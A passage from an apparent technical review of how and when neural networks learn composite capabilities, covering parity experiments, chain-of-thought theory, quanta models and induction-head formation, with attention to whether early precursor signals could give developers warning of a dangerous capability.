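Yao and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Their models looked up one link after another, with earlier links in shallower layers and later links in deeper ones. Four-link questions needed 100 times as much data as two-link questions. A curriculum cut this to five times, but mixing in easier questions did not reduce it. This need not conflict with the mixture theorem, because the two mixtures differ. Wang and colleagues gave every length equal weight, while Yao and colleagues kept the number of easier questions fixed as they added four-link ones. Easier tasks in a dataset are therefore weak evidence that a model will learn the hard one, unless the monitor also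 knows their share and order.

The format of the training data can change whether a model learns a combined function before or after its parts. Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, trained transformers to compute $b^{a^x}$ modulo 59, with $a$ and $b$ changing from one sequence to the next. Each sequence gave examples of $a^x$, $b^x$ and then the combined function. With ten examples of each part and four of the combined function, the models learned the combined function only after the parts. With four of each part and sixteen of the combined function, they learned to infer the combined function from its examples before they learned the parts, but they could compute it without those examples only after learning the parts.

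Lee and colleagues also trained models on the same tasks without putting the component functions and their composition in one sequence. These models reached high accuracy on the composition, but simple classifiers could not reliably read the intermediate values from their internal states. A monitor that looked for those values could have missed the capability. However, the classifiers could detect only values stored in linear form, so the models may have computed the intermediate values in another form.

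### Training on written-out steps

The lower bound assumes that training examples show only the final answer. If they also show the number reached after each step, every step becomes a one-step problem, and the bound no longer applies. Language models often train on such worked solutions and write out their own steps before answering, which is known as chain of thought.

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) analyses the general case of a model that applies the same unknown rule $T$ times. For a given richness of the set of possible rules, learning from final answers can require a number of examples proportional to $T$, while learning from written-out steps requires at most a number proportional to $\log T$. If finding a rule that fits single steps is feasible, so is learning the whole computation from written-out steps, but not necessarily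 from final answers alone. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) similarly derives a much better learning guarantee for parity, the product of all the plus and minus ones in an input, when training includes the intermediate products.

This matters for monitoring because a model can learn the single steps from long problems with full solutions, even if the training data contains no short tasks. The trained model also doesn't have to write the steps down. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on parities of $k$ inputs with all the intermediate products visible, and then removed those products in $\log_2 k$ stages. They proved that a specially designed transformer learns the task from a polynomial number of examples and ends up giving the answer in a single pass. Someone who saw only the last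 stage of training would find long problems and answers without steps, and it is supposed to be infeasible to learn the task from such data alone.

Written steps can also mislead someone who uses them to follow a model's progress. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (Pengmei, 2025) found that, in symbolic reasoning experiments, models early in training often gave correct answers while skipping or contradicting the steps they were supposed to follow. The steps and answers agreed only later in training. Training on steps sped up learning, but it did not overcome the difficulty of more complex tasks, such as finding the items that two lists share.

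Once a model has learned the single step, it may be able to solve problems that take more steps than its training examples. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that this depends on the structure of the task. If exactly one action leads from any given state to any other, as when turning a dial, a one-layer transformer trained on short chains can handle much longer ones. If many actions have the same effect on the current state, as with general permutations, they interfere with the model's attention, and it can handle chains only a constant factor longer than those it was trained on. But each round of training on its own worked solutions doubles the length it can handle. Five rounds would take it from 8 steps to 256 without anyone supplying a longer example. The warning time would then depend mainly on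 when a developer chose to run those rounds.

Extending a chain can also fail in ways that short tests don't reveal. In *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, Takanami and Pehlevan (2026) trained a simplified attention model to imitate the successive steps of gradient descent on regression problems. They showed it $K$ steps of each problem and then let it continue. Let $\tau$ now stand for the number of training problems and $\alpha$ for the number of data points in each problem, both divided by the number of input dimensions. The model reproduces the procedure exactly, at any finite length, if

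$$\tau(K-1)>\max(1,\,1/\alpha).$$

With at least as many data points as dimensions, showing 11 steps instead of 2 cuts the required number of problems to a tenth. With fewer data points than dimensions, errors can stay bounded, accumulate so that the squared error grows with the square of the number of steps, or compound and grow exponentially. When each problem had few data points, adding more worked steps at first made performance on long chains worse. A forecaster who saw long-chain performance fall as training data increased might wrongly conclude that the model was getting further from acquiring the capability.

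Easy examples also matter when a model may write out steps but training rewards only the final answer. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) explains that a correct answer does not show which steps were right, because a later step can make up for an earlier mistake. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied a task where a model must find the end of a chain of linked points. If enough training problems start close to the end, a one-layer transformer learns to follow the chain link by link, and this method also works on longer chains. If the share of such problems vanishes, even exponentially long training leaves the model's behaviour almost unchanged. A monitor could detect success on the short problems, but the model could then solve chains longer than any in its training data without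 a further stage of learning.

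## Parity tasks: when the parts come first and when they do not

The theorems so far rely on simplified networks and special training procedures. With parity tasks, researchers can run tests using ordinary networks and ordinary training. They can train dozens of small networks on the same task, leave out the examples that teach its parts, and check whether the networks still learn the whole task.

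The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise, so the parity of 1011 is 1. In a sparse parity task, each input is a random string of $n$ bits, but the answer is the parity of only $k$ of them, and the network must learn which ones. If we write each one as $-1$ and each zero as $+1$, the answer becomes a single product of $k$ coordinates. This is the hard case in the comparison with staircase functions.

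Parity tasks are well suited to studying whether the parts come first, because researchers know exactly what the parts are. For example, the parity of 16 bits is the parity of four smaller parities of four bits each. Knowing only some of the 16 bits doesn't help predict their parity.

The hard part is searching for the bits that matter. If three bits out of 50 matter, there are 19,600 possible sets, and about 20 examples usually contain enough information to identify the right one. But the number of steps gradient descent takes grows steeply with $k$, as it does for any long product.

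### Progress that the loss does not show

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained 15 kinds of small network to compute the parity of two, three or four bits out of up to 30. All of them could learn the task with a suitable learning rate, though not in every run. In almost all of them, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell suddenly.

The networks must have been making progress during the plateau, although it looks like a random search that eventually succeeds. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but in a million runs, none finished much sooner than the typical one. Runs that started from the same weights but saw different examples also finished at similar times.

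Barak and colleagues traced this progress to the gradient. At the start of training, the average gradient is slightly larger for the relevant bits than for the others. For one simple choice of starting weights, the gap is about $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, or 0.02 for three relevant bits out of 50, and detecting it takes on the order of $n^{k-1}=2{,}500$ examples. Training adds up this small difference over many steps until the weights on the relevant bits dominate. They proved that, for an idealised network, almost all the training time passes before the error falls from 50% to 49%. With four relevant bits, each in its own block of 100, about 1% of the training time is left when the error reaches 49%, ignoring constants.

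They also found that one measurement, the largest change in any weight since training began, rises during the plateau. It distinguishes a network that is learning a parity from one trained on noise. Its advantage as a precursor signal is that it can be computed without knowing which bits matter. However, it doesn't show what the network is learning. That is no problem when there is only one task, but when a network is learning thousands of things, any of them could be causing the weights to move.

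### Learning a 16-bit parity from 4-bit parities

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested whether networks need the parts to learn the whole. Each input had 64 task bits and four control bits, and each control bit corresponded to its own group of four task bits. When only one control bit was on, the task was to compute the parity of its group, which they call an atomic task. When all four were on, the task was to compute the parity of all 16 bits in the four groups, the composite task.

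When the training data contained equal amounts of all five tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite within two billion samples, usually in fewer than 200 million. The networks learned the atomic tasks first. When the data contained only the composite, none of 40 networks learned it within two billion samples, even though they saw five times as many examples of it in the same number of samples.

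The size of the search explains the difference. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four bits out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that can already compute the four small parities only has to combine their four values.

This experiment supports the claim about training more directly than any observed order of learning could, because it removes the data that teach the parts and leaves everything else in place. But zero successes in 40 runs are compatible with a success rate of up to about 7%, and a much longer run might succeed. Michaud and colleagues also call the task fairly contrived and say it is unclear whether real tasks show effects this strong. Of the 40 networks trained on the mixture, 13 did not learn the composite in the time allowed. For any of those 13 that had learned the atomic tasks, an alarm based on those tasks would have been false.

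Depth helped too. The 27 successes came from networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. With one hidden layer of 128 neurons, 19 of 40 networks succeeded, and with one layer of 361 neurons, which gives about as many parameters as the deeper network, 16 of 40 did. The deeper networks were also clearly faster. A natural explanation is that the first layer computes the small parities and the second combines them. But the atomic tasks also helped networks with only one hidden layer, which have no second layer to combine the parities, so part of the benefit must come from something else.

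Even in this task, the parts have no clear location inside the network. Michaud and colleagues trained other networks on two unrelated composite tasks, each with its own atomic tasks, and then removed as many neurons as they could while preserving performance on one composite. A little retraining often recovered some performance on the other. Some neurons mattered to both composites, and the amount of overlap varied with the random seed. A monitor that checked specific neurons for a particular part would need to have those neurons located again for each training run.

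A monitor could also easily test for the wrong parts, as with the doubling construction, because a parity task can be correctly divided in many ways. There are more than 2.6 million ways to divide 16 bits into four groups of four, and the model learned one of them because of the data it happened to be trained on. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) divides a parity differently, into the parity of the first relevant bit, the first two, the first three and so on.

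### The domino effect

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, call it a "domino effect" when a network begins to learn one skill just as it finishes another. This can happen even when neither skill depends on the other, although it looks like dependence. They also found the effect in two unrelated parity tasks, one with a tenth of the other's weight in training. The network made rapid progress on the lower-weight task only after it had finished learning the other.

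The cause was the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Plain gradient descent adds the gradients of the two tasks, so neither task delays the other, and a task that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to learn. Some other optimisers rescale each weight's gradient. In the extreme case they keep only its sign, and the common task, with its larger gradient, determines nearly all the signs until the network has learned it. The network then takes about as long to learn the rare task as it took to learn the common one. With Adam, the widely used optimiser in this experiment, the rarer task took about twice as long in total as the common one, instead of ten times as long. Changing the optimiser can therefore change the lead time between two skills severalfold, even with the same data.

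To find out whether dependence can also produce the pattern, they trained a network on three parities of a 32-bit string:

$$y_1=x_1\oplus x_2,\qquad y_2=x_3\oplus x_4,\qquad y_3=x_1\oplus x_2\oplus x_3\oplus x_4,$$

where $\oplus$ gives the parity of the bits it joins. The network started to learn $y_3$ just after it reached perfect accuracy on $y_1$ and $y_2$. This could have happened simply because a four-bit parity is harder than a two-bit one. So they replaced $y_3$ with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which is equally hard but has nothing to do with the first two tasks. The network learned it much later. Difficulty alone would have produced the same delay in both cases, so learning $y_1$ and $y_2$ must have helped with $y_3$.

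It is less certain how the first two tasks helped. They provide two useful intermediate answers, but they also reveal that bits 1 to 4 matter, and the control removed both kinds of help at once. In the merged-staircase theorem, knowing which coordinates mattered was enough to make a long product easy, so the network may not have used the answers to $y_1$ and $y_2$ at all.

*Physics of Skill Learning* also includes a simple simulation in which skills compete for a limited pool of training progress. It predicts the skills' learning curves from their frequencies and dependencies. If a skill needs only one of two earlier skills, a network can finish learning it while the other is still incomplete. A forecaster has the opposite problem of inferring the dependencies from the learning curves. The paper calls this extremely challenging and does not solve it.

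### Demand and complexity

When skills are independent and equally hard, their frequency can be enough to predict when a network will learn them. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, trained networks on five unrelated three-bit parities, the $i$-th of which appeared with a frequency proportional to $i^{-1.6}$. They modelled each skill's growth as an S-shaped curve whose speed is proportional to the skill's frequency. After fitting one constant to a network learning a single skill, they could predict when the five skills would appear. In this model, the second skill takes about three times as long to learn as the first, and the fifth about 13 times as long.

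So one skill can be a good precursor signal for another without being a prerequisite for it. The first parity was informative because the same process governed all five. But the forecast also required knowing the frequencies and that the skills were equally hard, and nobody knows either of these things for the skills in natural text.

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, September 2026) describes training as the acquisition of "quanta", reusable computations that a network gains abruptly and then applies to any example that requires them. Michaud and others had proposed in 2023 that networks acquire such units in order of frequency. The 2026 paper adds dependence between quanta. In its account, two quantities determine how long a network takes to acquire a quantum $q$. The demand $p_q$ is the probability that a training example requires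 $q$. The conditional complexity $\kappa_q(I)$ measures how hard $q$ is to learn for a network that already has the set of computations $I$.

The formula follows from counting progress. Let $d_q(I)$ be the progress the network still needs to make, and $s_q(I)$ the average push towards $q$ from an example that requires it. Only a fraction $p_q$ of examples require it, so with learning rate $\eta$ each step makes progress of about $\eta\,p_q\,s_q(I)$. The learning time is therefore

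$$T_q(I)\approx\frac{d_q(I)}{\eta\,p_q\,s_q(I)}\;\propto\;\frac{\kappa_q(I)}{p_q},\qquad\text{where}\quad \kappa_q(I)=\frac{d_q(I)}{s_q(I)}.$$

Their example is a network that learns to compute $x^8$. Even if every training problem requires $x^8$, it may be much easier to learn squaring first and apply it three times. Learning to square lowers the conditional complexity of $x^8$ without changing the demand for it.

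The test of this account uses a hierarchy of small tasks, each with its own two bits in a random string. A task at the top returns the parity of its two bits. A task lower down, called a child, first computes the parity of its own bits. It then combines that parity with the answer of its parent, the task above it, using NAND, which returns 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. Each training example gives the network the whole string, a label identifying one task and that task's answer, but not which bits belong to which task or how the tasks are connected.

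In a hierarchy of 60 tasks, the time to learn a task was almost exactly inversely proportional to how often it appeared in the data. Each extra level of depth added about 14% to learning time, so doubling a task's frequency offsets about five levels. Minniti and colleagues call this a "soft depth cost" and say explicitly that it doesn't show a strict prerequisite relation.

### A direct route to the whole

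They then trained networks on a two-level hierarchy and varied only how often a child task appeared in the data relative to its parent. The child is the composite, and the parent is one of its parts. When children appeared 1.1 times as often as their parents, the networks learned the parent first in all 96 parent–child pairs, counted across three random seeds. When children appeared 5 times as often, the networks learned the child first in 73 of the 96 pairs.

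Frequency alone can reverse the order in which a network learns the part and the whole. Suppose learning the part takes one unit of time, and the whole is three times as complex as the part for a network that starts from nothing but only one and a half times as complex for a network that already has the part. If the whole appears in the data $r$ times as often as the part, learning the whole directly takes $3/r$, while learning the part and then the whole takes $1+1.5/r$.

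| Ratio $r$ | Time to learn the part | Whole, learned directly | Whole, learned through the part | Pairs in the experiment with the whole first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 2.73 | 2.36 | 0 of 96 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 7 of 96 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.30 | 73 of 96 |

The complexities in this example are invented, and it ignores that questions about the whole can also help teach the part, but it shows two separate thresholds. At a ratio of 1.1, the network learns the whole fastest by learning the part first. At 5, it learns the whole before the part. At 2, it still learns the part first, although learning the whole directly is quicker. Someone who saw only the order in that case would wrongly conclude that the whole depended on the part.

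A model can thus learn the same target through its parts or directly, depending partly on the training data. A monitor that watched only the parents would have had no misses at a ratio of 1.1 and 73 misses out of 96 at a ratio of 5, on the same tasks. A developer who trains a model heavily on complete tasks and only occasionally on their parts moves towards the second situation. Monitoring therefore also requires testing the complete task and knowing how often it appears in the training data.

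This may seem to contradict the result that no network learned the 16-bit parity without its parts, but the two composites differ in how easy they are to learn directly. Write $A$ for the parent's parity and $B$ for the child's own parity, with $-1$ for odd and $+1$ for even. The child's answer is then

$$\tfrac34+\tfrac14\,(A+B-AB).$$

Both two-bit parities appear as separate terms, as in a staircase, so questions about the child provide a signal for each. The 16-bit parity is a single product with no smaller terms. Learning the child directly was possible in the first task but practically impossible in the second, so a forecaster would need to know which task a dangerous capability resembles.

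The formula is also a reason to be careful with the phrase "direct route". Minniti and colleagues judged the order of learning from the networks' answers. A network could compute the parent's parity internally while it learns the child and still be unable to answer the parent's own question, because that question has a different label. They also compared two explanations of the loss, one assuming that a network solves a task as soon as it has learned that task, and the other that it must also have learned the tasks above it. At a ratio of 5, the first matched the loss better, with a typical error of 0.07 bits against 0.14. That is consistent with a direct route but does not show what the network computes internally. If it does compute the parent's parity, a monitor that reads its internal state might give a warning where a test of the parent would not.

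With NAND, the loss also falls when a network has learned only one of the two inputs, which can provide a warning even without a separate test of the parts. Such a network can be certain of the answer whenever the input it has learned is 0, and has to guess when it is 1. Its loss should therefore settle at half a bit, compared with about 0.81 bits if it has learned neither input. In one run, a network learned one input of a composite by step 750, its loss stayed near half a bit for thousands of steps, and it first answered every test question correctly at step 11,400. With a parity, the same network would have stayed at chance until it had learned both inputs, so its score on the whole task would have given no early warning.

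A simple behavioural test can sometimes reveal which route a network uses. Lee and colleagues trained transformers to infer a combined function from examples, then gave them parts that did not match the combined function that followed. Models trained with many examples of the parts and few of the whole failed completely, so they must have relied on the parts. Those trained with few examples of the parts and many of the whole still improved slightly as they saw more examples of the whole, which suggests that they could partly infer it without the parts. Between these extremes, the traces of the parts in the models' internal states weakened gradually. So a network can use both routes at once, and there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether it uses the parts. Direct routes may also explain some of the cases in which the language models studied by Liu and colleagues learned a composite before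 one of its parts.

### Why size changes what a network learns

The order also depends on how much room the network has. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied networks that learn several simple prediction tasks at once. Each task consists of features of different strengths, and a feature's utility is its strength times the frequency of its task. They proved that the best network with room for $N$ features keeps the $N$ with the highest utility. For example, if one task makes up 92% of the data and another 8%, and the features of each have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the best network with room for three features uses all three for the common task. The common task's third feature has a utility of 0.10, compared with 0.08 for the rare task's best feature.

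A small network can also learn part of a rare task and then forget it. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for 1,280 steps at a time, then showed it in a concentrated dose. Small networks learned some of it from each dose but forgot it before the next, while larger ones retained it and built on it. They found similar effects of size in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters.

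A component skill can therefore trigger a warning at one checkpoint and be gone at the next. A capability's absence from a small model is also weak evidence that a larger model trained on the same data will lack it, because more common tasks may have used up the small model's capacity. Training the small model for longer would not necessarily change that.

### Finding parts that nobody designed

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the parts themselves. Minniti and colleagues also tried to recover the parts of a task from a network's training history. They trained a small transformer on 300 numbers to turn digits into English words, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". They grouped its predictions by when they improved during training, which gave 13 candidate quanta, and built a second model from these quanta.

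The second model predicted the same next word as the transformer about 85% of the time. It got 46% of complete number names right, compared with 70% for the transformer. For six of the 13 candidates, a simple description, such as the decision to end the number name, passed the accuracy threshold. Computations that the network acquired later tended to be needed less often, as the theory predicts.

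The method needs the saved checkpoints of a finished run, so it identifies the parts only after the network has learned the whole task. Minniti and colleagues have not yet shown that a second run would yield the same parts. The method could still suggest parts to monitor in the next model, if that model learns by the same route.

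## How induction heads form

Induction heads form without anyone designing them, but researchers know their parts almost as well as those of a parity task because they have reverse-engineered the finished circuit. They have also intervened on those parts during training, so induction heads are the best case outside purpose-built tasks for studying whether the parts form before the full circuit.

### A circuit that copies what came next

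If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely as the next word. More generally, if token A came just before token B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head makes B more likely. This works for any A and B, even in a random sequence, so the head is not simply recalling common pairs.

The circuit needs two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the token after it, so the position of "Dursley" also carries the information that "Mrs" came just before. At the second "Mrs", the induction head in the later layer attends to the position carrying that information, which is "Dursley", and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next.

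Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers during training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which for large models is 1–2% of the way through training. In the same window, the models became much better at learning from context, as measured by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. This difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of information) and then stayed there, whatever the model's size. Some predictions got worse, however. For example, after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", the models gave "Mrs Potter" a lower probability than they had before the change.

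To test whether the heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. They let each head mix the information it uses to find a token with the same information for the token before it, so the model didn't have to learn the previous-token part. One-layer models then learned from context, which they otherwise never did, and deeper models did so earlier. This is evidence about how the ability forms during training, because supplying one part of it made the full ability appear earlier. They cautioned that they had only 15 checkpoints for the large models, and that a more general change, such as learning to combine layers, might explain both the heads and the improvement.

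The evidence that trained models use previous-token heads for induction is weaker than it first looks. According to *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), removing eight of these heads from a one-billion-parameter Pythia model cut its accuracy on an artificial induction task from 4.05% to zero, while removing random heads did not lower it. Accuracy also fell to nearly zero in two other models, but it had started at 1% and 4.8%, and in one of them removing random heads caused most of the same drop.

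### Five computations in three subcircuits

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained a small two-layer transformer on images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained two characters with their labels, then repeated one of the characters, and the network had to give its label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the network had to copy the answer from the context. At first it learned only to pick one of the two labels it had just seen, and its accuracy stayed at 50% for a long time. Then its accuracy rose quickly to 99.99%.

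They divided the circuit's work into five computations:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. It copies that token's content into the current token.
3. The second-layer head picks out the right information from each token, both for comparing tokens and for copying.
4. It finds the token that matches the repeated character.
5. It copies that token's label to the output.

Researchers used clamping to see which computations delayed the others. They fixed the result of one or more computations at the correct value from the start of training and let the network learn the rest.

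| Fixed from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Long plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Computations 2–5 | Much the same shape |
| Whole previous-token part | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Previous-token part and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
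| Previous-token part and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| Previous-token part and matching | Copying | Smooth |

Singh and colleagues used these results to group the computations into three subcircuits. The first two computations form the previous-token subcircuit. The fourth belongs to the matching subcircuit and the fifth to the copying subcircuit, and each of these also includes part of the third. Earlier work focused on matching and often treated copying as easy, but the loss still had a plateau when the network had to learn copying and matching together.

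The second row of the table shows why choosing a precursor signal requires care. Attention to the previous token is a common measure of progress towards an induction head, but the sudden change still occurred when the model was given this attention perfectly from the start.

### Why the change is sudden

Singh and colleagues explain the suddenness with a model in which the network must learn three things whose product gives the answer. A version with single numbers is enough to show how it works. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the strengths of the three subcircuits, and let the task be solved when $abc=1$. With a squared-error loss, gradient descent changes $a$ at the rate

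$$\frac{da}{dt}=bc\,(1-abc),$$

and the other two in the same way. As with the weights when a network learns a single long product, each strength can hardly grow while the others are small.

If all three strengths start at 0.1, their product takes 9.1 units of time to reach 0.5. Fixing $c$ at 1 cuts this to 2.3 units, and fixing $b$ as well cuts it to 0.6 and removes the plateau. Halfway through the 9.1 units, each strength has risen to about 0.18, but their product is only 0.006. So each part grows slowly until all of them are partly in place.

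A monitor that could measure the strengths would detect them rising before the behaviour changed. But an alarm set to go off when they reached 0.5 would do so at 8.1 units, after almost nine tenths of the wait. An earlier alarm would have to rely on much smaller changes.

The subcircuits also respond differently to the data. With the other two held fixed, adding characters slowed matching but not copying, while adding labels slowed copying but not matching. In the full network, both changes simply delayed the drop in loss. Each subcircuit learns much faster alone, so short experiments on the subcircuits might predict how a change in data will shift when the full circuit forms. But a researcher must already know the circuit well enough to supply the correct values for everything outside the subcircuit being tested.

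Redundancy makes it harder to identify a circuit's parts by removing them. The network had several induction heads, and removing the strongest lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, although that head alone could reach 98% accuracy. Three previous-token heads also fed the induction heads in overlapping ways. A head could therefore perform a function even if removing it had no effect.

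### The order depends on what the data reward

The three strengths in the example rise together because they start equal. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that the three skills emerge in a fixed order in a simplified transformer. Copying comes first, then matching, then attention to the previous token, which is the reverse of the order in which the finished circuit uses them. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) had analysed the learning in the same order.

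Copying can start first because untrained attention averages over the whole context, and this average contains a little of the right label. Once the network copies from that average, matching the right label reduces the loss. Matching can then develop because the untrained first layer already gives each label's position a small share of the character or other item just before it. Once the network can match, training strongly pushes it to attend to the previous token. The previous-token head therefore forms last and quickly, so a forecaster waiting for it in this model would get almost no warning.

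Natural text can produce the opposite order. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) reports that previous-token behaviour jumped first in two Pythia models, though induction followed in the same short window. Previous-token behaviour probably came first because knowing the previous token is also useful for other things, such as assembling a word from its pieces. Language modelling therefore rewards attending to the previous token even without an induction head, much as a staircase target rewards its first term. In the simplified task, attending to the previous token is useful only as part of the induction circuit.

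The proof assumes that all weights start at zero and that only three quantities can change, so it doesn't establish the order of learning in ordinary models. But it does show that a forecaster can't infer the order of learning from the order of computation.

### Predicting formation from the training settings

The most accurate forecast of when induction heads form doesn't measure their parts at all. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with different batch sizes $B$ (the number of text sequences in each training step) and context sizes $C$ (the number of tokens in each sequence). They took the emergence point to be the step at which the best head's score on a repeated random sequence began its steep rise. It closely followed

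$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}},$$

where $U$ is the number of training steps. Across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, predicted and observed formation times, measured in tokens, had a correlation of 0.986. Model size made no significant difference.

With a context of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps for a batch size of 16 and 780 steps for a batch size of 512. But the larger batch needs about nine times as many tokens, 407 million instead of 46 million. Increasing the batch size can therefore shorten a lead time measured in steps while lengthening it in tokens.

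The training data also have to contain enough reliable repetition. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text, varying how often a token reappeared and how often the same token came next when it did. When 10% of positions repeated an earlier token, induction heads formed if the next token also matched at least 30% of the time, but not if it matched 20% of the time or less. When it matched only 10% of the time, they never formed, however often tokens reappeared. A model trained on text with too little reliable repetition might still develop a previous-token head, and an alarm based on that head would then be false.

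Artificial tasks can mislead forecasters about how context length affects the time language models take to form induction heads. Muşat and colleagues proved that, in one such task, this time grows with the square of the number of examples in the context. But Aoyama and colleagues found that longer contexts generally reduced the number of training steps needed in language models. They suggest that longer contexts make the search harder but, in natural text, also provide more tokens per step and more repetition.

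The formula is useful for a circuit that has already formed in many models. Its constants are fitted to those models' training runs, so nobody could fit such a formula for a capability that no model has yet shown.

### When one circuit replaces another

A model needs more than copying when the answer doesn't appear in its context. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on three tasks that assigned different labels to the same items. To label a new item, the network had to use four labelled examples to work out which task applied.

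The model learned in three phases, each with its own circuit. At first it ignored the examples and reached 30–40% accuracy by guessing among the item's possible labels. Next, its first layer attended to the labels in the examples but not to the items they belonged to, and accuracy rose to about 75%. Labels alone can help because they make some tasks less likely. Accuracy reached 100% in the final phase, when the first layer joined each item to its label, much as a previous-token head does, and the second layer attended to the joined pairs.

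As the final circuit formed, attention to the labels moved from the first layer to the second, and the first layer took on a different function. The network was therefore not simply adding to its earlier circuit. Anyone tracking the first layer's attention to labels would have seen it fall just as the full capability appeared.

When Minegishi and colleagues gave the network several heads per layer, different heads could specialise in different circuits at the same time. Accuracy then rose more smoothly, although the circuits still changed abruptly. A smooth performance curve therefore does not prove that the mechanism inside is changing smoothly. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, gradual changes in the parts produced a sudden change in the whole.

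### From copying to inferring a task

Some induction heads later take on another function. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares them with function-vector heads, whose output represents a task such as "name the country's capital". Adding that output to a model's internal state can make the model perform the task without useful examples. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads first behaved like induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction.

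An interval of 15,000 steps would give ample warning. Yin and Steinhardt suggested that learning induction first might help heads learn the more complex function, but they also considered that some heads might perform both. They proposed suppressing induction heads during training to test which explanation is right.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran a close version of that test. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on ordinary text but left out of the loss every token it could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the same pair. The model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than that of a normally trained model. Only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 80% on matching, compared with 12 in the normal model. Leaving the same number of random tokens out of the loss had almost no effect on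 copying in the first 5,000 steps, so the drop in copying came from which tokens they left out.

The model still learned tasks whose answers it could not simply copy, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing those of Greece and China. It averaged 19.5% accuracy on 34 such tasks, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. When the examples never contained the correct answer, it outperformed the normal model, scoring 22.1% compared with 15.1%. Both models developed the ability at about the same time and formed function-vector heads.

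This ability therefore probably doesn't require strong induction heads, even though they form long before function-vector heads in ordinary training. The experiment doesn't rule out a weaker dependence, because some matching survived and the main comparison used one random seed per condition. But an alarm that went off only after several strong induction heads had formed would have missed the capability in the altered run.

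The 2022 result is also ambiguous because "in-context learning" can mean either performance on tasks given by example or the difference in loss between early and late tokens, which is what the 2022 work measured. Yin and Steinhardt found that, in models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads that were not also among the top function-vector heads hurt performance on these tasks about as little as removing random heads. But in the larger models, removing induction heads damaged the loss measure more than removing function-vector heads did. A precursor of one kind of in-context learning is therefore not necessarily a precursor of the other.

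### What a dangerous capability would lack

An induction circuit is small enough for researchers to fix two of its subcircuits and train the third. They know its parts because they first worked out how fully formed induction heads work, and they can score every head automatically by giving the model a random sequence twice. Nobody has a comparable account of the circuits a model would use in a long network attack. Such an attack also requires many skills and feedback from the machines under attack, so supplying all but one of its parts during training would be far harder.

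The training signal differs just as much. In Şahin and colleagues' data, induction could predict 13.2 billion of the 41.7 billion tokens, or about 660,000 per training step. Complete records of successful network attacks are presumably much rarer, although code and descriptions of computer systems are common.

That difference could lengthen the warning, because a model might learn the common parts long before it could combine them. It would also make false alarms more likely, as with any widespread skill. A circuit also does not have to form early in training. In one training run of the language model OLMo-2, the number of heads that retrieve information from the context stayed low for about 2 trillion tokens and then rose abruptly, according to *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026).

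## Forecasting a capability from signals inside a training run

In language models, a previous-token head usually forms before the model can do induction. To forecast from this pattern, someone has to predict in advance when induction will appear in a particular training run, then count the errors. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did this with small transformers.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings and different random seeds. The training text came from an artificial language in which the next token depends on the current one and passages repeat at varying distances. A model that can copy from an earlier passage predicts the repeats better. Howe counted induction as present once this copy advantage reached 2 nats at two evaluations in a row. An advantage of 2 nats makes the correct token roughly seven times as likely. The alarm triggered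 when the previous-token score of a first-layer head reached 0.10.

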